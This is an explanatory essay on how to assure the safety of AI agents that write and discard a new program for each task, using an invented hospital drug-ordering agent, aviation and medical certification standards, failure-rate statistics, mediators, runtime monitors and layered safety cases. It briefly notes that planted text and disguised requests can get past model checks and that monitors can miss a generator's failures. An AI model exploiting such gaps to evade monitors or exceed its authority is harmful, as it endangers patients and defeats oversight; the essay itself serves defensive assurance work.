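# Assuring the safety of AI agents that write a new program for each task

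## Agents that write a new program for each task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides what to do and ordinary software carries it out. In some agents, the model writes a short program for each request, and the software runs the program and then discards it. The model writes a new program even when a request closely resembles the previous one.

Most methods of establishing that software is safe assume that the program lasts. A reviewer reads it before release, a regulator authorizes a particular version, and after an accident a court can ask an expert what was wrong with it. These methods are hard to apply to a program that runs once, for a second or two. Whoever is responsible for an agent that writes such programs has to look for assurance elsewhere: in each program's text just before it runs, the authority it has, its actions as they happen, the record it leaves, or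 the process that produces it.

A *generated program* is code that an AI agent writes for one task and runs without human review. The *generator* is the model that writes these programs, together with its prompt and settings. The *harness* is the fixed software around the model that runs its code, gives it tools and returns the results. A *tool* is a function, such as a database query, that the model or its code can call. An *effect* is an operation that changes something outside the program, such as a payment, a database write or a drug order. A *trace* is the sequence of actions in one run. A *specification* is a statement, precise enough for a machine to check, of what a program must or must not do.

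### From request to discarded code

The older way for an agent to act is the single tool call. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the hosting company Cloudflare, describes how this works. The model emits a special marker followed by a structured message that names a tool and its inputs. The harness pauses the model, calls the tool and feeds the result back as new input. Every result passes through the model, even when the model only copies it into the next call. Varda and Pai think models are better at writing code than at making tool calls, because their training data contains a great deal of real code but only contrived examples of tool calls.

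Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' spending against their budgets. If the model makes a separate tool call for each employee, the check takes 20 rounds and the model has to process thousands of expense items. The model can instead write one script that does all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent.

The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program. The harness starts a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and executes the program there. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses while the operator's own application performs the call and returns the result. The program then resumes. Intermediate results stay in the sandbox. The model receives the program's final output and either answers the user or writes another program.

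Discarding the code after each task is easy. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a service that runs each program in a fresh runtime and carries no state over to the next. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that Cloudflare's sandboxes start in a few milliseconds, so a developer can create one for every user request, run a single snippet and discard the sandbox. The list price for a one-off program is $0.002, which is usually negligible beside the cost of having a model write it. The operator can still keep the program's text, because OpenAI's service returns it as part of the response.

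Some agents keep their code. Anthropic notes that an agent can save a working program as a function for later use, and Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026) describes one way to load code for a single execution and another for code that will serve later requests. The system in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) writes a new program for a new kind of task, tries it on variants of that task, and then reuses it with new values. As with ordinary software, someone has time to examine a saved program, which makes it easier to assure than a program that is used only once.

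### An invented example: the hospital agent

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A hospital runs an agent that takes requests from doctors. For each request it writes a program that reads a patient's record and orders a drug. Three rules apply:

- **Rule 1:** the total daily dose never exceeds 600 mg.
- **Rule 2:** the program reads the allergy record before it places any order.
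- **Rule 3:** the program touches no other patient's record.

A doctor asks for an evening dose of a painkiller, here named D, and the model writes this:

```
patient   = "P-1042"
allergies = read_allergies(patient)
orders    = read_orders(patient, drug="D", day="today")
total     = sum(order.mg for order in orders)
if "D" not in allergies and total + 200 <= 600:
    order_drug(patient, drug="D", mg=200)
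```

The patient has had none of the drug that day, so the program orders 200 mg and all three rules hold. An hour later the doctor asks for several smaller doses over the rest of the evening. The model writes a different program, with a loop that places three orders of 150 mg. Like the first program, it reads the allergy record and checks the daily total, but it checks the total only once, before the loop begins. The check passes because 200 plus 150 is under 600. The loop then brings the day's total to 650 mg, which breaks Rule 1.

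The rules are of different kinds. Rule 1 limits a total that several programs may add to. Rule 2 concerns the order of events within a trace. Rule 3 is an outright ban that covers reading, which is not an effect, as well as writing.

Real systems are more cautious than the invented agent, which places orders by itself because safety depends most on the checks in that case. OpenAI advises developers to keep writes and approval-sensitive actions out of generated programs by default, and to require approval before any high-impact action. A hospital that followed this advice would let the program calculate the dose and have a doctor confirm the order. The basic pattern already exists in medical research. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026) describes agents for analysing brain images whose core action is to write and run a program for each instruction.

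### Three forms of generated program

How much of a program anyone could examine before it acts depends on when the model writes it.

**Code written one step at a time.** In 2022 and 2023 several research groups had language models write code to control robots and game characters. At about the same time OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter plugin, which let users ask for code and have it executed immediately (*Leveraging Large Language Models to Build and Execute Computational Workflows*, 2023). *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general method, CodeAct. Each action is a piece of Python, and the model sees its output or error message before writing the next piece. The paper compares 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks by writing code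 and 53.7% with the next best format.

In this form, the program isn't complete until its last piece has run. The hospital agent would write a snippet to read the record, look at the result, and only then write the code that places the order. Nobody could check the order in advance, because its code would not exist yet.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents working on websites should commit to a complete program before they see any web content, mainly so that text planted on a page cannot steer them into new actions. To find out how often this is possible, they sorted by hand the 860 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that 81% could be done by a fixed program that uses no model while it runs. The other 19% needed a model to interpret data along the way, for instance to decide whether a review is negative, but their steps could still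 be fixed in advance, so none of the 860 tasks needed replanning.

Piet and colleagues judged what was feasible but did not run an agent on the tasks. Their judgment assumes that every site offers a complete and trustworthy programming interface, but the interface that comes with WebArena's own forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. Some requests also cannot be written as a program in advance. For example, an agent told to read someone's email and do whatever the messages ask cannot know its steps until it reads them.

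Commercial products sit between these two forms. The model writes a whole program for one stage of a task, reads the output, and may then write another. Cloudflare introduced its version, which it says was inspired by CodeAct, in September 2025, and Anthropic described the same approach that November. OpenAI added it with GPT-5.6, which was scheduled to launch on July 9, 2026 (*Introducing GPT-5.6 series*). Whether this saves money depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, a project-management agent with 75 tools used about 38% fewer billed input tokens (the units of text a model reads) at the same accuracy, but on customer-service tasks with only one or two sequential calls per turn, code cost about 8% more. Agents will therefore probably keep working step by step wherever each action depends on the model's reading of the last result.

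**A component regenerated for each deployment.** Here the "task" is a place where software will run, and the generated program may run there millions of times. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes the rule a web cache uses to decide what to discard when it is full. People supply a template for the rule, a checker that rejects code outside the template's limits, and an evaluator that scores each candidate on recorded traffic. The model writes 25 candidates a round for 20 rounds, with the best two so far serving as examples for the next round. All eight resulting rules matched or beat 14 established ones on the traffic they were written for. On other recordings from the same collection, one rule beat all the established ones on 48% of the recordings, and another did so on 14%. This variation is the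 argument for writing a new rule for each deployment. *Vulcan* (2025) restricts the model further, to writing small decision functions that keep no memory between calls, while developers retain the mechanisms that carry out the decisions.

Some programmers want to treat ordinary software this way. Chad Fowler, in *Regenerative Software*, proposes regenerating code instead of maintaining it, and trusting it based on evaluation instead of who wrote it. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library. He had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions, interface and evaluations. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records came to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the module. The experiment covered only one small module, but the ratio gives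 some idea of how much developers must keep to be able to discard the code.

### What changes and what stays fixed

The program changes from one task to the next, but the generator, harness, tools and specification stay the same until somebody updates them. The two hospital programs have different structures and place different orders, but both call the same `order_drug` function and are subject to the same 600 mg limit.

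The generator stays fixed only until the vendor replaces the model or the hospital edits the prompt. After that, every program comes from a different generator. Even an unchanged generator can write two different programs for the same request, because a language model's output is usually partly random. One program might check the total inside the loop and the other before it.

### What review, version control and testing assume

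Code review is practical when a person can read the program before it runs, and when the program will run often enough to justify the time. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One point out in *STELP* (2026) that many agents have to execute code immediately after generating it, so they can't wait for a human to approve it. Volume is also a problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each program would get through 480 in an eight-hour day, so a service that generated a million programs a day would need more than two thousand reviewers. Zite, an app-building company that uses Cloudflare, already handles millions of execution requests a day, though these may not all be new programs.

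Version control is the practice of storing every change to a body of code, usually with its author and reason. It relies on each version being an edit of the one before, so that a reader can review only the changes. Neither of the two hospital programs is an edit of the other, so a line-by-line comparison would be of little use. Developers also build what they learn into long-lived code. Treude imagines a service whose code contains a safeguard for retrying failed transactions, added after an incident and never documented or tested. When agents regenerate the service from its requirements and tests, the new version passes every check but lacks the safeguard. One-off programs have this problem constantly, because anything learned from Monday's program is missing from Tuesday's unless somebody writes it into the prompt, the tools or the specification.

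Testing is normally done on the program that will run later, but a test of the first hospital program provides no evidence about the loop in the second. The hospital could test each program on made-up patients in the seconds before the real run, but if the same generator writes the tests, it may overlook the running total in both the program and the test. Generated tests can also check nothing. Treude cites a project that replaced 86 interdependent services with agent-written code, where the team threw out the first generated test suite for this reason. Testing a large sample of programs is more informative, but it measures how often the generator makes mistakes and can't establish whether the next program is correct.

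Even a program that stays the same can be hard to test if a model helps run it. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for a business programming language for agents, found that one compiled program can produce different outcomes from run to run. It therefore runs each program written in a single attempt three times and counts the task as passed if any run passes every check. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can write, but a hospital would want all three runs to pass.

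One objection is that human review never worked perfectly either. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) recalls first asking how anyone would know that unread code was correct, then recognizing that reading it had never settled the question. Reviews are among the more effective ways to find defects, but they miss some, and programmers who rely on tests often fail to notice the test they did not write. Seemann discusses Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code* and announced in July 2026 that he no longer reads his agents' code and relies on tests and quality measures instead. Martin has since partly retreated from this approach. Seemann thinks the standard should be whether the new process beats the human one, but he does not say that it already does.

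He is right that perfection is the wrong standard. But Martin's agents produce code that lasts, so it can go through hours of tests before release, and someone can fix defects found later. The hospital's second program has no such period for testing and repair, because it runs only once. By the time anyone notices the missing check, the program has finished and the orders are in the system, so correcting its code would help no one. Any repair has to go into something that will still be there for the next request. Seemann distinguishes errors that people can correct afterwards, such as a miscalculated discount, from errors like the software fault in the Therac-25 machine that gave patients fatal radiation overdoses. A wrong drug order can be either kind, depending on whether someone catches it before the patient takes the dose.

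## What a safety certificate can attach to

A safety certificate, like a repair, is useful only if it applies to something that will outlast the current request. In aviation and medicine, certificates have normally applied to a specific version of the software.

### Evidence about one version

Makers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into levels from A to E by how serious a failure would be and lists the objectives a developer must meet at each level. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The developer gathers evidence for each objective, such as plans, reviews and test results, all for one identified piece of software.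 If crews can load software into equipment already on an aircraft, there must be a way to verify the loaded software's part number. A developer who modifies approved software first does a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and what needs verifying again.

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, works in much the same way. It has three classes of software, based on the harm a failure could cause. The manufacturer records which version it released, how it built that version, and which outside components it used, including their versions. It changes the software only in response to an approved request, then repeats any verification that the change has invalidated. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can also authorize some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

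Under either standard, every program the hospital agent writes would count as new software, so a change impact analysis, which covers modifications, would not apply. The hospital would have to gather evidence from scratch for each request.

In aviation, DO-178C allows for "user-modifiable" software, which an airline can change within set limits after approval without going back to the regulator. The developer has to show that none of these changes can interfere with the rest of the system. Regulators therefore accept code they have not seen, provided the evidence covers the barrier around it.

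An agent writes a new program for each task, but the generator that produces the programs, the boundary around them and the developer's process remain from one task to the next. A safety certificate could cover any of these three.

### The generator as a qualified tool

Aviation developers can already trust code partly because of the tool that wrote it. They often describe a control system as a formal diagram and have a code generator translate it into source code. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify such a tool, which means gathering enough evidence about it that developers can skip some checks on its output. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of avionics testing tools, a code generator for Level A software needs the strictest of five qualification levels because it can insert an error into software that will fly. A tool that only checks other work needs one of the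 two least strict levels because it can at worst miss an error.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains what justifies trusting a qualified code generator. The toolmaker writes down every rule by which the generator turns its input into code. Reviewers check that the rules are correct, and tests check that the tool follows them. Developers can then skip most reviews of the generated source code, but they still have to analyze its worst-case running time and memory use, and confirm that the tool processed every input file. DO-330 also describes a scenario in which qualifying the tool and verifying a representative set of input files can replace some tests of the generated code. Qualifying the tool once replaces work that developers would otherwise repeat for every version. However, Pothon estimates that qualifying a code generator takes about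 as much effort as developing the flight software itself.

The hospital would like the same arrangement, but a language model has no rules for reviewers to check. Its behavior comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody has written down how it should translate "several smaller doses over the rest of the evening" into code. Testing on representative inputs works for a conventional generator because it applies the same rule to every input of a given kind. Such tests are weaker evidence for a language model, which may write a correct program for one wording of a request and a faulty one for another.

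A developer can reuse a tool's qualification unchanged only for the same version of the tool. This is a problem for language models because vendors replace them often. The tools used to build a qualified tool can also need qualification. According to FAS, an industry forum on aeronautical software, they need it at the four stricter levels wherever nobody verifies their output. For a language model, these tools would be the training software and perhaps the other models that wrote or graded its training data.

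An operator could fix the model version and remove the randomness from its output, so that the same request always produced the same program. This would make tests repeatable, but testers still would not know what the model would write for a request they had not tried.

DO-330 also covers the case where a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, and this suits language models better. According to Pothon, the checker has to cover every objective that the output must meet. The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker, and no single mistake should affect both. Developers can arrange this by using separate teams or different technical methods. By that standard, a second language model would be a poor checker, and a small conventional program that tries to prove a property of each generated program would be a better one.

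### Counting clean tasks

The alternative is to ignore how the generator works and count how often it fails. Suppose the hospital runs the agent on *n* test tasks and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%, set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were any higher, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be less than 5%.

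After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.001, or one failure per thousand tasks. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail ten times a day and still be within that bound.

| Clean test tasks | Upper bound on failure rate | Average failures at that rate, with 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.000027% | 1 a year |

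The test gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A single failure among the 3,000 tasks would raise the bound to about 0.0016. If the hospital then edited the prompt to prevent that failure, it would have a new generator, and the count of tested tasks would restart at zero.

One clear advantage of counting over tool qualification is that randomness in the model's output does no harm, because the calculation already treats each task as a draw from a random process. But the tasks in use must come from the same process as the tasks in the test, and this condition can fail in several ways.

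The mix of requests may change. Suppose that 1% of the 3,000 test tasks asked for split doses, the kind of request that led to the faulty loop. The hospital then has only 30 clean split-dose tasks, so its upper bound on the failure rate for those requests is 3/30, or 10%. If a new ward starts using the agent and half of all requests become split doses, the overall failure rate could be about 5%, fifty times the original bound, without any change to the software.

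The model may change too. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining several safety checks. They point out that anyone who updates or replaces the model has to estimate its failure rates again from new runs.

A fault that ordinary requests would trigger once in a billion tasks can occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when the testers disguised the requests. A bound on failures derived from ordinary traffic therefore does not cover attacks that use text planted in a patient's record.

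Finally, the tasks may not be independent. Bensalem and colleagues raise this problem for the steps within one run, since each step depends on what came before. Counting whole tasks avoids much of the problem if every task starts fresh. The hospital's tasks do not quite start fresh, because the daily total in Rule 1 carries over from one program to the next. A fair test would count whole patient-days instead, and there are fewer of those than tasks.

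### Very low failure rates

The table's last row requires 11 million clean tasks, and safety-critical engineering often has stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

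They also considered whether a developer could do better by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Someone who improves an agent by revising its prompt after each failure faces the same difficulty, because past fixes can suggest a trend, but establishing how reliable the latest version is requires new tests.

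These figures are for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing takes less time for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the same target would take 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems because these are not real-time software, but an agent is closer to them than to a flight controller, and its operator can run thousands of tests at once.

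The harder part of testing an agent is judging the results. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes testers longer than producing it. If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each test program, 3,000 programs would take 250 hours and 11 million would take more than 900,000 hours. The hospital could automate the judging, but the bound would then be only as reliable as the automatic judge.

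Other researchers have disputed how much pessimism is justified. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For agents, these views are compatible. A few thousand well-chosen tasks can show that a generator is too unreliable to use, or that it is good enough for work where people can correct mistakes, but not that it can safely order drugs unsupervised.

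### The boundary around the program

The hospital could instead certify the fixed software between a generated program and the outside world. This software includes the harness and could also include a *mediator*, a trusted component that checks each effect a generated program proposes and is the only software able to perform effects. The mediator would have the only working connection to the drug-ordering system. Before passing on an order, it would add the dose to the patient's total for the day and refuse the order if the new total exceeded 600 mg.

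A mediator has a version number, a specification and a long life, so the methods in DO-178C and IEC 62304 apply to it with little change. Engineers can review it, test it directly with thousands of bad orders and analyze each later modification. They can then claim that the day's orders will stay within 600 mg whatever program any model writes. In the loop of three 150 mg doses, the third order would fail because, with the first program's 200 mg, it would bring the day's total to 650 mg. Replacing the model or attacking it with planted text would not affect this claim, although either would invalidate a failure rate measured on the generator.

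The claim is also much narrower. A program could still order 600 mg for a patient who should have had 200, or leave out a drug the patient needed. The mediator's total is right only if it includes the orders staff enter by hand. For Rule 3, the boundary also has to restrict which records a program can read. A boundary can also be safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues note that, in their own design, a sufficiently cautious layer could block every action and still be certified.

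### Combining layers in a safety case

Since each kind of evidence leaves gaps, an operator will usually need several kinds. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital might start with the claim that the agent does not cause serious overdoses on general wards, divide it into smaller claims about how often the generator writes a faulty program and about what the mediator refuses, and support each with test results or proofs. The argument connecting the smaller claims needs as much scrutiny as the evidence for them.

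A *runtime monitor* is software that watches a program's actions as they occur and can block them. Suppose a generator fails on 0.1% of tasks and its monitor misses 5% of failures. Multiplying these rates gives the share of tasks that end in an unblocked failure only if the 5% applies to the failures this generator produces. In that case, the share is 0.1% × 5% = 0.005%, or one task every two days at 10,000 tasks a day.

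Suppose engineers tested the monitor by planting 1,000 errors, most of them single orders above 600 mg, and it caught 950. If the generator's own failures are mostly loops of small doses, the monitor might miss 60% of them. The combined failure rate would then be 0.06%, or six unblocked failures a day. If the monitor missed all of the generator's failures, the rate would stay at 0.1%.

The remedy is to measure the monitor on natural failures, but these are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitor would have to catch 60 out of 60 to show that it misses no more than 5%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the generator has to run about 60,000 tasks to produce that many failures. Testing the generator and monitor as one system would take the same 60,000 tasks, with no unblocked failures, to show that the rate of unblocked failures is at most 0.005% (5% of 0.1%). Splitting the system into layers therefore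 saves no testing when the evidence for every layer is statistical. It helps when a layer's evidence does not depend on how the generator goes wrong, as with a mediator that engineers have verified for every possible order.

Butler and Finelli made a related objection to an older technique, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system takes a vote among the versions. The reliability claimed for this technique depended on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates, and that it was not plausible enough to assume.

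Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to combine layers without assuming that they are independent. Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and, with a stated probability, what it guarantees about its outputs. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the method is called *assume-guarantee* reasoning. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot moves, a user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. An operational layer then checks whether current conditions allow the robot to act, and might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. During the visit, a functional layer limits the robot's speed and force.

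In an illustrative example, the user, operational and functional layers have success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The simplest bound assumes the worst case, in which the layers never fail on the same task. The failure rates then add up to 5 + 10 + 8 = 23%, so the robot is safe on at least 77% of tasks. A better estimate uses conditional rates, which measure how often the operational layer succeeds on plans that have passed the user layer, and how often the functional layer succeeds on plans that have passed both. If these are 94% and 96%, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. One weak layer can keep the simple bound low even when the others are strong. With the operational layer at 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% increases it only to 73%.

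The paper's simple bound and conditional calculation are correct, but a third formula, presented as a lower bound, is actually an upper bound. It adds back the rates at which pairs of layers fail together but ignores the cases where all three fail. With the paper's own figures, it gives 83.0%, while the exact value is 82.6%.

The effect of shared weaknesses also depends on how the layers relate. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so fewer tasks go wrong in total when failures fall on the same task than when they fall on different ones. When a monitor backs up a generator, harm occurs only if both fail, so coinciding failures make harm more likely. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on one language model may all fail at once. They add that using a different model for each layer helps only partly, since leading models share much of their training data.

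Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least three stages, because information about the plan, the state of the world and the movement itself arrives in that order. The argument is strongest for robots. A drug-ordering agent has no continuous movement to control, but its information also arrives in sequence. The hospital can examine the program's text before it runs, but can be certain of the patient's total dose for the day only when each order is placed. Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification and say they are not yet deployable certificates, mainly because no existing method reliably estimates all the rates.

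### The developer's process and AIUC-1

A certificate can also cover how a developer works. Aviation gives limited credit for this. Under the FAA's circular, a company with established processes from an earlier edition of DO-178 can keep using them for new software if it has used them on a certified product of at least the same level, has not changed them significantly and knows of no deficiencies in them. The new software still needs its own evidence. For an agent, a certified process would remain valid through every change of model and prompt, but it would provide little evidence about the next program the agent writes.

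Certificates made for agents combine process review with testing. The most developed is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which pairs certification with insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC first helps the applicant close gaps in its policies and technical controls, then tests the system against hostile scenarios that include planted instructions, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. BSI, a standards body, audits policies and operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in launching an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

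The requirement most relevant to generated programs is D004. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces it in a version that predates the standard's April and July 2026 revisions. D004 is mandatory and requires the company to appoint outside experts to evaluate the system's tool calls at least every three months, including for "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope". The company shows compliance with a report on the risks tested, the methods and findings, and the progress of any fixes. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists similar quarterly tests for invented facts, out-of-scope answers and other high-risk outputs, and a requirement for safeguards that prevent unauthorized tool calls.

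AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response uses the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund to show how a company's controls and independent testing can be combined. The company would show that it had configured which tools the agent can use (control D003.1), set limits on rates or transactions (D003.2) and kept records of tool calls (D003.3). It could also require human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4). An independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. For the hospital agent, most of this evidence would concern the boundary. The tester might ask for another patient's record or try to push the day's total past 600 mg through many small orders.

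D004 does not set a number of test tasks or a maximum failure rate. The 3/*n* rule would not apply to the results anyway, because testers choose scenarios to provoke failures instead of sampling ordinary requests. A clean report means that competent people tried to make the agent misbehave and failed. This is useful evidence, but it does not give a failure rate for ordinary requests.

AIUC states in its submission that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is adequately controlled. It recommends that financial institutions define the whole system they are assessing, including the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and any ability to run code, and that whatever is affected by a change to any of these be reassessed. Quarterly testing would not meet this recommendation. At 10,000 tasks a day, the hospital agent would write about 900,000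 programs between tests, and a vendor could replace the model the day after a test.

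## Writing the rules that the checks enforce

The hospital's three rules stay the same when a vendor replaces the model. Automatic checks need rules like these to compare with a program or its actions, whether the check is a tool that examines the program's text before it runs, a mediator that checks each order, or a script that searches old traces for violations.

Because a specification lasts, people have time to examine it. A pharmacist cannot read 10,000 programs a day but can spend a week on three rules, and the hospital can control later changes to those rules as strictly as aircraft makers control changes to their code. However, a mistake in a rule also lasts, and it lets the same error through in every program, not just in the one written for a single request, until someone notices.

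### From a sentence to a formula

Under Rule 2, the program must read the allergy record before it places any order. A person will assume this means the record of the patient who is getting the drug, but someone has to spell that out for a machine. The explicit version is that before the program places any order for a patient, it must have read that patient's allergy record in the same run.

*Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, is a common notation for rules about the order of events. It treats a trace as a series of steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "the program orders a drug for patient A" is either true or false. Formulas combine these statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and with operators that refer to other steps. Three of these are enough here:

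- **G a** ("always"): *a* is true at this step and at every later one.
- **F a** ("eventually"): *a* is true at this step or at some later one.
- **a U b** ("until"): *b* is true at this step or at some later one, and *a* is true at every step before that.

Let order(p) mean that the program orders a drug for patient *p*, and read(p) that it successfully reads *p*'s allergy record. Rule 2 then becomes:

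```
for every patient p:
    ((not order(p)) U read(p))  or  G (not order(p))
```

The first half means that no order for *p* comes before a reading of *p*'s record. The "until" operator also requires the reading to happen eventually, so this half alone would reject any program that had nothing to do with *p*. The second half allows programs that never order anything for *p*. Standard linear temporal logic cannot express "for every patient", so in practice the checker copies the formula for each patient.

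Rule 3 is simpler and can be written as G (not touches_other), where touches_other means that the program reads or changes another patient's record. Rule 1 has the same form, G (not over_limit), but ordinary code has to add up the doses to decide whether over_limit is true, because temporal logic has no arithmetic.

A translator could easily leave out the patient in Rule 2:

```
((not order) U read)  or  G (not order)
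```

In English, this means that the program places no order until it has read an allergy record, but the record can be any patient's. This sounds like the hospital's original rule, and a checker would accept and enforce it because it is a valid formula. Another tempting version, G (if order(p) then F read(p)), seems to pair every order with a reading, but it requires the reading to come after the order because F refers only to the present and future.

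| What the program does | Correct rule | Patient left out | Version with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads A's allergies, then orders for A | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Reads A's allergies, then orders for B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Orders for A, then reads A's allergies | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The formula that omits the patient gives the right answer on every run that involves only one patient, so a hospital that tested it only on such runs would not find the error. Rule 3 might still catch the mix-up, since a program handling a request about patient A should not touch patient B's record. But if a request covered a whole ward, Rule 3 would have to allow both patients, and only Rule 2 could stop the order.

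### How often language models translate correctly

Few doctors or pharmacists can write such formulas, so researchers have tested whether language models can translate English rules into them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning.

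Those figures come from *Planetarium* (2024), by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, and describe two particular models. The benchmark uses PDDL, a language for describing problems to a planner. A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The models received an English description of a task and a file defining the possible actions, and had to write the starting state and goal in PDDL. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

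Many different PDDL files can describe the same problem, so the researchers wrote a program to check whether two files mean the same thing. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any implied goal facts, and tries to pair the objects so that all the facts match. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its problems had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. The highest score, 34.2%, went to Google's Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. Many errors concerned notation. Models often assigned types to objects in domains that did not use them, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

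Newer models do better than these results. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models about 60 Planetarium problems and up to three attempts at each, with feedback from automatic checks. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got them all right. Almost all of these answers were correct on the first attempt. The sample does not seem unusually easy, because an older and smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, got only 27% right without an example and 42% with one.

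Rosa and colleagues also tried problems with quantities and durations, which are closer to Rule 1. The two stronger models' answers passed all the automatic checks at least 93% of the time but matched the reference answer only 7% to 25% of the time. The comparison was strict and could reject a correct answer, so the true share of correct answers lies between these figures.

Tests with temporal logic are more relevant to the hospital than tests with PDDL, because safety rules restrict how an agent may complete a task, while PDDL problems describe the task to complete. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas, expressed them in English and asked models to translate the English back into formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 63%, with slightly better results when the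 prompt included examples. Success fell as the formulas became more complex, and some had temporal operators nested nine deep, far deeper than any in the hospital's rules. Some of the English was also faulty, and the researchers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases after reviewing those that no model had translated correctly. Average scores then rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) ran six models five times on each of 15 requirements from real software documents and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. If errors were independent, a model that got 83% of rules right would translate a set of three without error 57% of the time and a set of ten 16% of the time. More recent models will probably do better, but the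 mistakes show what a reviewer should look for.

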